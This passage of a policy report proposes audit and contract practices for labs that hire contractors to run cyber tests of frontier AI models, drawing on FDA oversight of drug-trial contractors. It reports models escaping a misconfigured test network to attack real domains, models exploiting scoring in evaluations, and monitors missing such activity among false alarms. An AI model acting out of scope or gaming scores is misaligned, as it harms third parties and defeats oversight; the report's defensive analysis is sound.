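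Each duty mostly goes to the party with the relevant knowledge. The contractor knows how it wired the network, while the lab knows how the model tends to behave and can read its reasoning as it works. They need each other's knowledge most when wording the test's scope. Anthropic's prompt told its models that they had no internet access, which was a claim about machines that Irregular had set up. If someone at Irregular had been required to certify that claim, they would have had a reason to test it.

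The contractor keeps the logs because its machines produce them, and keeping records is the one duty even the device rules let a sponsor pass on. The five working days a drug sponsor gets to stop a trial would be too long for an agent that can attack a real company within hours, so whoever is watching a run needs the authority to stop it immediately.

Of the duties in the table, telling victims has the weakest check. An escape embarrasses both the lab and the contractor, so neither has much reason to speak up if the other stays silent. An independent evaluator with access to the logs would be a better checker, where one is available. Anthropic's plan to have METR review its incidents, with access to all the transcripts, is a step towards this, although it came after the incidents.

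Naming two parties for each duty carries a risk, since each may be less careful because the other is also checking. A good remedy is in the FDA's manual, which has inspectors find out who has the final say on each outsourced activity and whose written procedures the two companies followed. If Anthropic and Irregular had asked each other those questions about internet access before the tests, they would probably have discovered their misunderstanding. In the example, the lab should decide whether a run starts, but only after the checkers for isolation, names and scope have signed off.

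Transferring duties doesn't need much paperwork. Under the drug trial guideline E6(R3), a service provider can use its existing quality processes if they are fit for the purpose, so a contractor with 50 employees could use one set of procedures for all its clients. The parties should also update their agreement when the transferred work changes significantly. For a cyber test, adding live internet access to make a scenario more realistic should count as a significant change.

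### Control over the test and independence of the findings

A lab can't be accountable for a test it can't inspect or stop. But a lab with those powers can also interfere with the result. It could halt a run that was going badly for it and cite safety, or set the scope so narrowly that the model never gets a chance to show the dangerous skill. If the evaluator needs the lab's permission at every step, its findings are hard to call independent.

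*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) shows that outside evaluators are already in a weak position, often with limited access to the model and days rather than weeks to test it. AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give outsiders more access, partly so that others can repeat the tests and developers can't pick out only the runs that suit them. More supervision by the lab would seem to work against those aims.

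A lab's technical control over a test can affect what the test finds, even when the lab means well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. The request is reasonable because cruder agent software can make a model look weaker than it is, so using Codex should reveal more danger. But it also means the lab is choosing part of the setup used to test its own product.

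The power to stop a run raises the same problem. OpenAI cites an AISI cyber range evaluation in which performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A lab that stopped runs early out of caution would make the test safer but also lower the model's score.

The lab can control containment while the evaluator controls the findings. Drug trials already divide authority similarly. The sponsor answers for the trial, but under E6(R3) only ethics committee members who are independent of both the sponsor and the investigator should vote on whether it may go ahead. The sponsor may give the committee information but takes no part in the decision. The sponsor can also appoint an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews results as they come in and recommends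 whether to continue, change or stop the trial. In some trials, another committee judges whether patients' outcomes meet the protocol's definitions, typically without knowing which treatment each patient received.

This precedent has limits. The data monitoring committee is optional and can only advise the sponsor that set it up. More importantly, no equivalent of the FDA examines an AI evaluator's results afterwards. The evaluator may be the last outsider to look at a model before release, so it needs stronger protection than a CRO does.

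In an AI test, the evaluator would choose the tasks, score the results and decide what to publish. The lab would confirm that the test environment was isolated and watch for anything leaving it. It could stop a run only on triggers that both sides had agreed on beforehand, such as traffic to an outside address, and never because the model was getting close to an alarming result. The evaluator would publish the number of stopped runs and the reason for each, so there would be a record if the lab abused a trigger.

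Responsibility for a test's scope is the hardest to divide, because scope affects both containment and findings. The lab has a good claim to decide which systems the model may access, but not which skills the evaluator measures on them. If the lab thinks a skill is too dangerous to test in a particular environment, it should have to pay for a better environment rather than drop the test.

Evaluators also have their own reasons to accept the lab's checks. OpenAI's playbook warns that a model able to browse may find a task's answer online instead of solving it, so an open internet connection can make the score unreliable as well as harm third parties. Labs have a legitimate interest in how outsiders handle a model with lowered safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a real cyberattack. They think safeguards from other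 industries, such as agreed rules of engagement and separation of duties, can probably control such risks.

The objection matters little for a contractor that only supplies machines and scenarios, since it has no findings to protect. It matters most for a firm like Irregular that also publishes assessments. Such a firm would do well to keep the two jobs separate, so that a lab can inspect its machines as closely as it likes without influencing its conclusions.

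### When a government institute runs the test

Part 312 allows a "governmental agency" to be a sponsor, and an organisation that starts a trial and runs it with its own employees is still the sponsor. On these terms, AISI is the sponsor when it decides to test a model on its own ranges with its own staff, and a company that builds a range for it is a service provider. AISI would then take on the duties that the table gives to the lab, including telling victims. The lab would be more like a manufacturer supplying a drug for someone else's trial. The lab should still tell AISI what it knows about how the model tends to behave, because AISI has no other way to learn some of this in advance.

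It is often less obvious who initiated the test. According to OpenAI, when AISI evaluated GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI's experts built a custom harness to attack the model, using malicious queries that OpenAI had provided, so both organisations shaped the test. The lawyers in Eglovitch's report saw a similar difficulty in drug trials, where the arrival of less traditional sponsors makes it harder to tell which party is actually responsible.

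Under E6(R3), a trial may have several sponsors where local law permits, and all of them hold any responsibility that their agreement doesn't assign to one of them. This suits joint AI tests better than the default in section 312.52, which depends on everyone knowing who the sponsor is. If a lab and an institute both held every unassigned duty, such as checking the network, neither could blame the other for failing to do it.

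A government sponsor also needs someone to check its work. An agency that sponsors a US drug trial has to apply to the FDA like any company, and the FDA can ask for its records. No comparable body oversees AISI, even though agents in one of its own tests have acted against real people. A lab could test how well AISI's ranges are isolated without influencing its findings. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, could do the same and would have no product at stake.

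## Choosing a contractor and auditing it

A lab that stays responsible for a contractor's work needs to know whether the contractor can do it properly. Drug sponsors find this out largely through audits, in which people acting for the sponsor examine the contractor's staff, systems and records. Monitors, not auditors, follow the trial from day to day. Auditors also lack the legal powers of government inspectors, so they can see only what the contract entitles them to see.

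### How a sponsor audits a CRO

A qualification audit takes place before the sponsor hires the CRO. *5 ways sponsors can prepare for increased clinical trial fraud scrutiny*, a guide from the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, advises sponsors to ask for references and look into a CRO's reputation and any trouble with regulators. Auditors, usually from the sponsor's quality department or a specialist firm, then examine the CRO. They should have no part in the work they are judging. They ask for written procedures, training records, evidence that the computer systems work as intended, a list of subcontractors and the log of past errors. Good auditors also trace one result from a finished study's final report back to the raw data, because written procedures only show what staff are supposed to do.

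Routine audits repeat this examination during the contract, more often where a mistake would do more harm. Some audits are remote. The FDA Group, a private firm unconnected to the regulator, lists among its recent work on-site qualification audits of drug manufacturers and remote audits of how sponsors oversee laboratory work they delegate to CROs.

A for-cause audit follows a warning sign. ProPharma's *Understanding For-Cause Audits* describes one at a drug manufacturer that began with a single questionable timestamp. The sponsor asked whether this had happened before, reviewed old production records, and decided within days to send auditors to the site. The consultancy warns that such audits rarely stay confined to the batch that prompted them.

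Auditors commonly grade each finding as critical, major or minor. A critical finding is a problem that could endanger people or make the results unusable. A major one could become critical if nobody fixes it, and a minor one is a lapse with little effect.

The contractor answers audit findings with corrective actions, which remove the cause of a fault that has occurred, and preventive actions, which remove the cause of one that could occur. Irregular stopped the immediate harm by disabling the scenario with the matching name, but this did not remove the cause, which was a name check that missed a little-known domain. Improving that check would be a corrective action. Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run is also preventive, because somebody could register a real domain after the first check. Each action needs an owner and a deadline. The auditor closes the finding after seeing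 evidence that the work is done, and ideally checks again some months later to see whether it helped.

Audits seldom find critical problems. The FDA Group's *A Few Lessons From Our Recent Audits* (2026) lists fifty findings from the first quarter of the year, at contract laboratories and several other kinds of supplier, none of them critical. The suppliers may have been good, or audits may be poor at finding the worst problems. ProPharma found 20 problems at a supplier that had already been through a qualification audit, which had covered the critical systems unevenly. ProPharma sells audits and chose the example, but it shows how much two audits of the same supplier can differ.

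### Cetero Research in Houston

Cetero's Houston laboratory measured how much of a drug reached people's blood. Many of its clients made generic drugs and needed bioequivalence studies, which test whether a copy delivers the same amount of the drug as the original. In July 2011 the FDA announced that companies might have to repeat or confirm studies the laboratory had carried out between April 2005 and June 2010 (Fierce Biotech, *FDA Notifies Pharmaceutical Companies that Studies Conducted by Cetero Research May Require*). Cetero's own investigation covered 1,780 studies (CenterWatch, *Cetero says FDA’s actions ‘difficult to understand’*). ProPublica reported that about 100 drugs had been approved in the US based at least partly on the suspect work (reprinted in Scientific American as *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*).

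The laboratory's staff had falsified the times at which they prepared blood samples. The inspection findings in FDA (2010) include at least 1,900 cases in which door-card records show that the technician entered the building after the recorded start of the work.

The FDA also objected to unofficial "prep" runs. Chemists put samples through the measuring instrument before the official run, kept no record of what the samples were, and apparently manipulated these runs so that results would meet the acceptance criteria. Inspectors who returned that December found similar runs called "equilibration". FDA (2010) noted that these preceded 35 of the 36 official runs in one study from autumn 2009, months after Cetero had learned of the allegations.

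The allegations came from Cashton Briscoe, who operated one of the instruments. He complained to the company through a lawyer in April 2009 and called the FDA in June. He had photographs, before-and-after copies of altered documents, and information about a hidden set of computer files for failed runs. Cetero reported the allegations to the FDA later that month, hired an outside auditor, and blamed six chemists.

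Cetero had also given its chemists a reason to cheat. It paid them by the number of runs they completed in a day, and some doubled or tripled their income with extra runs. A chemist who stopped to document a failed run and recalibrate the machine lost money.

The published accounts do not describe what Cetero's clients had audited, but the fraud would have been hard for them to see. A client reviewing its own study would have found tidy paperwork, because the failed runs were elsewhere. Patrick Stone, an FDA investigator who had visited the laboratory for years, noticed that its records were strangely free of errors and often had gaps, while other laboratories gave him piles of failed tests and explanations. He told ProPublica that he and his colleagues should have asked why Cetero's records were different, but they realized what the difference meant only after Briscoe called.

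Data problems at one contract research organization (CRO) led the FDA to downgrade more than 100 generic products. Citeline's *Could Sponsors’ Supply Chain Policing Have Caught Alleged CRO Fraud?*, which covers the case, points out that a client's auditors have less authority than FDA investigators. If the investigators missed the fraud for years, the auditors had little chance of catching it, and agency inspectors may have been the only people who could have.

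Still, finding two of the clues at Cetero did not require legal powers. Any client could have asked how the laboratory paid its chemists and requested the door-card records for the days when it processed the client's samples. Those records were useful because the chemists did not write them. An auditor is much more likely to find a false entry by comparing a handwritten record with one that a machine creates automatically than by rereading the handwritten record.

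Some clients learned of the problem late. Cetero said it called its sponsors when it reported the matter in 2009. But Banner Pharmacaps, which made ibuprofen capsules, told ProPublica that it first learned of it from the FDA in August 2011, and Merck said it also learned of the misconduct from the FDA. Merck had bought the company whose drug Cetero tested, so a call might not have reached Merck. A client can't order a for-cause audit over misconduct it doesn't know about.

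### Synapse Labs in Pune

Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, India, also ran bioequivalence studies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed more than 400 medicines that Synapse had tested for companies in the European Union. It found enough evidence from other sources for only about 35 of them and recommended suspending or refusing authorisation for the rest (EMA, *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*, 2023). EMA cleared one more after a re-examination, and the European Commission made the outcome binding in May 2024 (EMA, *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*, 2024). EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work.

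Spain requested the review after an EU inspection raised serious concerns about the firm's quality management system, according to EMA's *Start of union reviews* (2023). Inspectors found irregular study data, inadequate documents, and weaknesses in the computer systems and procedures for managing data.

The EMA did not mention clients' audits in its statements. But Synapse's clients had less excuse for missing its weak computer systems and procedures than Cetero's clients had for missing hidden files, because a qualification audit is supposed to examine systems and procedures. Synapse's clients may have confirmed that it had procedures without testing them. They may also have assumed that other clients had already checked a CRO that had worked on hundreds of medicines.

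Irregular data are usually, but not always, harder to catch. At Panexcell, a CRO in Mumbai, Austrian and German inspectors found samples from different patients that were "exceptionally similar", according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*. A client might have seen this by comparing the raw results of its own study, but not by reading only the procedures.

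A whistleblower exposed the problem at Cetero, and government inspectors exposed the problems at Synapse and Panexcell. This is a poor record for clients' audits, but the sample is biased, because a client whose audit catches a bad contractor can quietly hire another one without the public hearing about it. Still, the cases show that a contractor can supply unreliable data to many clients for a long time without any client's audit stopping it.

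Audits of AI contractors should be better at finding containment errors than drug-trial audits have been at finding fraud, provided the auditor tests the equipment instead of asking the contractor about it. Cetero's chemists were hiding what they did, whereas Irregular seems to have made an honest mistake about its network, and a contractor that doesn't know about a fault has no reason to keep an auditor away from it.

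### What to examine at a testing contractor

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the security risks of letting outsiders test a closed model. It comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, and the contributors included Omer Nevo of Irregular.

The matrix by Hurel and colleagues rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. A "high" rating means the access is a primary way for the threat to occur, and an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the threat meaningfully worse, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. They describe the ratings as indicative and expect them to change with context.

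A lab can use the matrix to decide how deep an audit should go. The table below lists four types of access from the matrix and adds what an auditor might ask to see for each, based partly on the controls the paper recommends.

| What the contractor has | Risks that the matrix rates high | What an auditor asks to see |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to send prompts to the model | Getting around its safeguards | Who has a login, how staff protect it, and when it expires |
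| Test results and related data | Accidental exposure | Where the files are, who can open them, and when the contractor deletes them |
| The tools and network around the model | Access that continues after the job ends | Accounts and connections still open from earlier projects |
| Ability to alter the model | Tampering, getting around safeguards, real-world misuse, and access that continues after the job ends | A record of every change, and why the test needs this access at all |

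A typical cyber test needs only the first three types. But if the lab has switched off the model's safeguards for the test, it should treat real-world misuse through ordinary prompting as a high risk, because an intruder would need only a stolen login. The matrix rates this risk as medium, presumably because an intruder would normally have to defeat the safeguards first.

An incident in April 2026 shows why logins matter. Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's environment (VPN Central, *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*). Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations because of its skill at cyberattacks. The access reportedly began on 7 April, the day the company announced the model. The users belonged to a private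 online group interested in unreleased AI systems and reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no evidence that the problem had spread beyond the vendor's environment.

This case shows that a lab can restrict a model carefully and still lose control of it through a supplier. The reports don't say that the vendor tested models, so the case doesn't count as another failure of a testing contractor. Hurel and colleagues recommend requiring a security assessment of evaluators before they receive access, along with hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and a check for dormant accounts. An audit covering those controls would at least have examined the relevant risk.

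The same audit could have passed Irregular without anyone noticing the open network. The paper covers people who steal, misuse or accidentally expose a model, and deliberately excludes models that misbehave on their own. The matrix even marks real-world misuse and accidental exposure as not applicable in the row for tools and network access. That made some sense while the worry was about intruders, but the 2026 incidents involved models getting out, so a qualification audit has to check for both.

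To check outbound connections, the auditor should ask which test environments can reach the internet, who decides this, and how staff confirm that a closed environment is closed. The auditor should then pick an environment and watch someone try to connect to an outside address from it. The contractor should also be able to show how it chooses fictional names for its scenarios, when it last rechecked them, and what it does when a target machine fails partway through an exercise.

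An auditor should also test log monitoring in practice, because it is hard to tell from a written description whether it works. Irregular explains that existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate attacks as suspicious, so real problems are easy to miss among the false alarms. The auditor could plant a harmless connection to an unapproved address in an otherwise normal run and see whether anybody notices.

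### Whether an audit would have caught the open network

A questionnaire probably would not have revealed the problem. If Anthropic had asked whether Irregular isolated its test environments, both companies might have accepted a "yes" that each understood differently. Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests, so it could have honestly answered that it isolates environments when a test calls for it.

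Reading a random sample of transcripts would not have helped much either. Anthropic counted six harmful runs among 141,006, so an auditor who read 500 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of picking at least one of them. The auditor would have needed to read roughly 15,000 to have a 50% chance.

An auditor would very likely have found the open network connection within minutes by trying to load a public website from one of the affected test machines. The harmful runs were rare, but as far as anyone has said, the connection that made them possible was open the whole time. This check requires no legal powers, and Irregular would have had no reason to refuse it.

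The audit could still have missed the fault if it came at the wrong time. A lab that qualified Irregular in 2025 might have tested an older environment, or one that staff had set up for the visit. The faulty isolation seems to have lasted from January to about June 2026, which is long enough for quarterly audits to have found it, but not annual ones. The auditor would also have had to test the settings used for real orders.

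A good audit would probably have caught the open network, which a conventional one might well have missed. But even a good audit can only establish that a contractor had a sound way of checking isolation on the day of the audit, so someone still has to carry out the check before each run.

### Auditing a contractor that works in days

Auditors can't examine each of Irregular's orders, because thousands of runs are due in 48 to 72 hours and settings vary between experiments. The lab can instead audit the contractor's standing equipment between orders. If most tests run on a common base of servers and network controls, auditors can approve a particular version of that base, and the contractor can reuse it without a new visit. Any change to that version would need a fresh check, as would any scenario that requires the internet. Only the new parts, such as the names and the target machines, would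 then need checking under time pressure.

Auditors should also examine the deadline. Lahav reportedly said that time pressures had played a part in the isolation failure. Irregular's engineers had no known reason to falsify anything, but a contractor that sells fast delivery can have incentives similar to those of Cetero's chemists, because stopping to investigate causes delays. Auditors should ask how the contractor rewards its staff and whether an engineer can hold back an order without a manager's approval.

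They should also ask for examples. A contractor that has run tens of thousands of simulations ought to have records of failed isolation checks, crashed targets and late deliveries. If it has none, the auditor should be suspicious, as Stone later wished he had been of Cetero's perfect files. The lab must not punish the contractor for honest records, or the next audit will find fewer of them.

The lab shares responsibility for the timetable, since it sets the release date. If the auditors conclude that a contractor can't check its environments properly in three days, the lab may have to order the tests earlier or accept fewer runs. That finding is awkward for auditors who work for the lab, which is a good reason for them to report to someone outside the team launching the model.

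Because these tests can move quickly, there is a case for starting a for-cause audit within hours of a warning. A single log entry showing a connection to an outside address could be enough to trigger one. The lab should pause the contractor's other tests on the same equipment during the audit, since a fault in that equipment would affect all of them.

### Several labs, one contractor

One contractor's failure can affect many clients, as it did with Synapse. Lachman Consultants' *Continued Complexity Of A High Profile CRO Data Integrity Case* makes the same point about Cetero. Unreliable data at a CRO can affect the pending and approved products of every client, whereas a drug company's unreliable data puts only its own products in doubt. Similarly, Irregular's open network let models from four competing labs get out.

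Sharing a contractor also hides repeated failures from the clients. Models from several labs attacked the same real domain, but each lab could see only its own transcripts. Only Irregular could compare them all, and doing so would have exposed its own mistake. Each of Cetero's clients likewise had only a few of the 1,780 studies.

Cleanup also becomes harder. The FDA could not tell from its own records which drug applications depended on Cetero's studies, because most of them were on paper, so it had to ask the drug companies. By 2013, almost three years after its first 2010 inspection of Cetero, it had received submissions for 53 drugs and finished reviewing 21. A lab can prepare with little effort by recording which contractor and which version of the test environment produced each result. It would then know at once which published safety claims to reconsider.

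Labs could use more contractors, but few firms are qualified. They could instead share the cost of one thorough audit. A contractor with 50 employees would struggle to host four sets of auditors every quarter, and four hurried visits would probably find less than a single long one.

The Cetero case is a precedent. For studies from March 2008 to August 2009, the FDA accepted results that had passed an independent audit, on terms set out in its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*. Each sponsor could hire its own auditor or use the one Cetero had already hired. Every auditor had to follow the FDA's audit plan, examine all of Cetero's part of each study, and certify that the audit was independent. Cetero had to give auditors access to its raw data and computer systems. Sponsors had to send the FDA the full report, whatever it concluded.

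Labs could copy most of this. A common audit plan would stop them from choosing an easier audit, and a rule that every client receives the findings would stop the contractor from telling only the client that complained. Labs have no equivalent of the FDA to write the plan or receive the reports. CAISI or AISI could write the plan, even without the power to enforce it. AISI buys test ranges from contractors and so has an interest as a customer, which may make CAISI the better choice.

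A weakness of shared audits is that every client misses what the auditor overlooks. If the supplier in ProPharma's example had served four companies that relied on the same qualification audit, all four would have missed the same 20 problems. Labs that share an audit should change auditors from time to time. Each lab should still run its own test of the internet connection, because the test is so quick that sharing it saves almost nothing.

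Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle, since the labs compete with one another. Jointly paying an auditor seems fairly safe. The labs would be at risk if they then agreed to stop using a contractor that failed, which the contractor could challenge as a boycott, or if the audit reports revealed when a rival planned to release a model. They can reduce both risks if each lab decides alone whom to hire and the auditor reports on the contractor without naming its customers. The standard should also be public and affordable enough for new contractors to meet, or it will protect the incumbent from competition. Labs would still need legal advice, and a cautious lawyer may prefer four separate audits.

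Secrecy limits what the auditor can share. A full report on Irregular could disclose the abilities of unreleased models, the designs of private tests and methods for breaking into real software. A leaked solution would also spoil the test for future models. So the auditor should send findings about the shared equipment to every client, but send anything about a particular model or its transcripts only to the lab that owns the model. The auditor would need access to all the transcripts, because otherwise nobody independent could spot several labs' models attacking the same outside address.

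Irregular says companies should agree on a framework for exchanging transcripts before they need one. Hurel and colleagues recommend joint security standards. They also suggest modelling information sharing on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate against terrorist material. The Frontier Model Forum could organise a shared audit more quickly than a new body could, because it already exists and AI companies belong to it. But those companies are the contractors' customers, and they helped cause the problem by failing to check the network. The auditor should therefore be free to report that a client gave a contractor the wrong instructions or too little time.

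## Writing the agreement, including who pays for harm

A lab needs a contractual right to audit a testing contractor, demand prompt notice of an escape, or halt a run on the contractor's machines. Drug companies put such terms in a quality agreement, a contract that states who performs and who approves each task affecting quality. These agreements come from drug manufacturing rather than clinical trials.

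### Quality agreements in drug manufacturing

Many drug companies pay other firms to make, package or test the products they sell. The FDA's 2016 guidance, *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs*, calls the client the "owner" and the other firm the "contract facility". The FDA recommends a written quality agreement because contracts between the two sometimes leave it unclear who does what.

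The agreement usually begins with its purpose, definitions and a way to settle disagreements. Most of the rest divides the work between the owner and the facility. It should specify who approves each batch, when the owner may audit, and what the facility must tell the owner about problems that inspectors find. It also covers sites and equipment, ingredients and their suppliers, product specifications, laboratory testing and records. The FDA considers quality control and change control the most critical parts. Change control means deciding in advance which changes the facility may make on its own and which need the owner's approval.

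Prices, delivery terms and limits on liability belong in a commercial contract separate from the quality agreement. FDA inspectors may read the quality agreement, and the separation lets the owner hand it over without revealing what it pays the contractor. The FDA also wants quality staff from both companies to help draft the quality agreement. The equivalent in AI testing would be to involve the engineers who build the test environment, because they are the most likely to notice when the two sides mean different things by "no internet access".

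The guidance is only advice, but binding regulations support it. Section 211.22 of the drug rules in the eCFR makes the owner's quality unit (the staff with authority to reject a product) responsible for approving or rejecting drugs that a contractor makes for the owner. Under section 200.10, *Contract facilities (including consulting laboratories) utilized as extramural facilities by pharmaceutical manufacturers* (eCFR, 1975), the FDA regards a contractor's plant or laboratory as "an extension of the manufacturer's own facility".

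Under Section 200.10, the FDA may also tell a client, including the sponsor of a drug trial, what it found at the contractor. It treats the contractor as having agreed to this by taking the work. The FDA does not accept that a contractor can keep the results of studies validating its test methods from the client as trade secrets.

A quality agreement can't relieve either party of a legal duty. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical cases based on patterns its investigators often see. In one, the agreement makes the owner responsible for maintaining the equipment at a plant that makes an injectable drug. The owner neglects the maintenance and seals leak, but the plant keeps producing. The plant has broken the rules even though the agreement made maintenance the owner's job, and the owner appears to have broken them too. In another, a plant adds reclaimed powder to a drug without recording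 it, and the FDA rejects the plant's defence that its records meet the terms of the agreement.

Two of the cases involve testing laboratories. In the first, a laboratory repeatedly reports passing results for samples that failed. The owner has never audited the laboratory, although its written procedure requires an audit every two years. In the second, a laboratory gets results outside the permitted limits and does not fix the problem because the test method came from the owner. In both cases, the FDA could hold the laboratory and the owner responsible.

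In the last case, a plant tells the owner that a powder is separating and the process needs a redesign. The agreement requires the owner's approval, but the owner refuses, and the plant carries on with the flawed process, which puts the plant in violation. A testing contractor could easily end up in the same position if it asks for two more days to check a network and the lab, which has already fixed a release date, refuses.

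These cases come out this way because the law already places duties on both companies. AI testing has no such body of law, so an agreement between a lab and a contractor has to create the duties as well as divide them.

### Two owners that relied on their contractors

The FDA applied the same reasoning to Vilvet Pharmaceutical, a company in Pennsylvania. Vilvet's quality agreement with its manufacturer required both to comply with section 211.22 but left the approval of every batch to the manufacturer. In its warning letter, *Vilvet Pharmaceutical* (2019), the FDA told the company it was "ultimately responsible" for approving or rejecting batches and faulted it for not reviewing them. Vilvet had also approved a warehouse that had marked staff training in good manufacturing practice "not applicable" on a questionnaire.

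This is a US rule. European rules would let an owner assign final approval to an outside party, according to *Warning Letter*, a trade note on the Vilvet case.

Safrel Pharmaceuticals, in New Jersey, told inspectors in January 2026 that its quality staff did not oversee its suppliers and contract manufacturers at all. One of those manufacturers had failed to comply with the rules across multiple FDA inspections. Safrel promised to sign quality agreements with all its suppliers, but FDA's *Safrel Pharmaceuticals LLC* (2026) called the response inadequate, partly because Safrel had not explained how it would detect a contractor that broke the rules.

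Vilvet's agreement had a bad term, and Safrel had no agreements. Neither was checking the work, and a good agreement alone would not have made them check it.

### How drug trials borrow the form

The 2016 guidance covers drugs made for sale and does not explicitly apply to clinical trial materials. But the FDA says quality agreements can be "extremely valuable" in contract research and development, and trial sponsors commonly sign them with CROs.

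A typical set of trial contracts includes a master services agreement with the commercial terms, a work order for each trial, the written transfer of obligations, and a quality agreement. The quality agreement covers matters such as audits, subcontractors, and how soon the CRO must report a serious departure from the protocol. The documents have to be consistent. If the transfer of obligations gives monitoring to the CRO but the quality agreement gives it to the sponsor, each company can cite a document that makes the other responsible.

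### What labs have asked for since the incidents

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July disclosures. It has since resumed them, after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August.

By default, partners should run cyber tests with no internet access and verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that the task is solvable. Prompts should define the scope with instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. A monitor should watch each run, alert a person and end the run if the model goes out of scope. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to decide whether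 they can reliably catch and stop a model that goes out of scope.

These practices would have dealt with most of the known faults in the Irregular tests. But they are almost entirely technical, and a drug quality agreement covers much that they do not.

| Subject | Drug quality agreement under the FDA's guidance | Anthropic's published practices |
|---|---|---|
| Who does each task | Names the owner, the contractor or both | Give nearly every task to the partner |
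| Audits | Allows routine and for-cause audits | No provision |
| Notice of problems | Explains how the contractor reports them to the owner | The monitor alerts a person, but the partner has no stated duty or deadline to tell Anthropic |
| Subcontractors | Sets terms for using them | No provision |
| Changes | Lists those that need the owner's approval | The partner rechecks isolation before each evaluation, but other changes need no approval |
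| Records | Says who keeps them and how the owner can get them | The partner monitors the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, with no period for keeping the logs |
| Breach | Leaves damages to the commercial contract | No provision |

Anthropic's private contracts may fill some of these gaps. If they don't, Anthropic has no sure way to learn that a partner has stopped following the practices. It acknowledges that before the incidents it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after testing.

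The practices also place few obligations on Anthropic as a client. The company says it follows them internally, but that is not a promise to its partners. A contractor has good reason to want one, because one of Anthropic's models could not leave a broken test after the company misconfigured its own harness.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations came before the disclosures and deals with whether test results are valid, not with containment. It is still useful for drafting a contract because it lists what a test report should contain, including the harness, the budget and the checks for cheating. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which estimated the length of task the model could complete, measured by the time a human would need. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when human reviewers threw out the runs in which the model had exploited the scoring. A lab that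 pays for a score but not for a review of the transcripts may therefore get a very misleading number.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn about tasks that can't be solved. OpenAI worries that a broken task makes a model look weaker than it is, while Anthropic worries that the model will look for a solution outside the test environment. A contractor that checks each task beforehand addresses both problems.

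In August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, approves internet access and lowered safeguards, and handles credentials. It also promised clearer processes for notifying and escalating incidents, which Anthropic's practices lack. OpenAI did not specify the terms it would set on any of these topics. Later that month, it said it planned to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely, aiming to alert safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, as Claims Journal reported. A contractor running OpenAI's models would need a similar target for the lab's staff to hear of an escape that quickly.

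Irregular promised an open white paper on best practices, and OpenAI expected to contribute to it. A white paper could supply good technical standards, but it binds nobody until a contract refers to it.

Labs and contractors can already adopt government guidance in the same way. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including retaining evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for systems like those in this report. Under their definitions, a control incident happens when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and this breaks the operator's limits or weakens human oversight. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Parties that use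 these definitions won't have to argue later about whether an open network counted as a problem before any model used it.

The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026. It covers tests with reduced safeguards and warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A contract should cite a dated version of any such document, because the American agencies expect the technical details to keep changing.

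### Ten clauses for a cyber test

The clauses below are for a contractor that builds and hosts a cyber test for a lab. They assume the parties have attached a list of who performs and who checks each duty. The time limits are rough judgements, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording.

1. *The parties will sign a one-page description of each test, including every outside connection. "Isolated" means that the model can reach nothing outside the test environment except the service that runs the model.* Anthropic blamed the open network partly on a misunderstanding, and a signed definition would probably have exposed it.

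2. *No test will start until a named person at the lab has seen the results of the containment checks and approved the start. That person may refuse only on containment grounds.* The lab keeps final approval, as a drug owner does under section 211.22. The limit on refusals protects the findings of contractors that also publish assessments.

3. *The contractor must not run a test that it believes is unsafe, whatever the lab instructs, and the lab will not penalise it for raising the concern.* This deals with the FDA's separating-powder case. Without it, a contractor on a three-day deadline risks losing money by being careful.

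4. *The contractor needs written approval to change network connections, hosting or fictional names. The lab must tell the contractor before changing the model, prompt or harness.* A change by either party can undo a check that the other has already made. The list is short because a contractor that needed approval for every change could not work at the speed labs want.

5. *The contractor may use subcontractors only with the lab's consent, must hold them to these terms, and answers to the lab for their work.* A hosting company can leave a network open as easily as the contractor's own staff can.

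6. *The lab's auditors may examine the test environment on five working days' notice, or at once after a warning sign, and may try to reach the internet from any machine. The contractor may not withhold evidence about isolation as a trade secret.* The second sentence adapts section 200.10 to the part of a contractor's work that a lab most needs to see.

7. *Each party will tell the other within one hour of suspecting that a model has acted out of scope, or could have, without waiting for confirmation.* AISI detected unusual activity in its own tests on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but told OpenAI on 3 August, by OpenAI's account. Legal deadlines for telling the authorities would apply separately.

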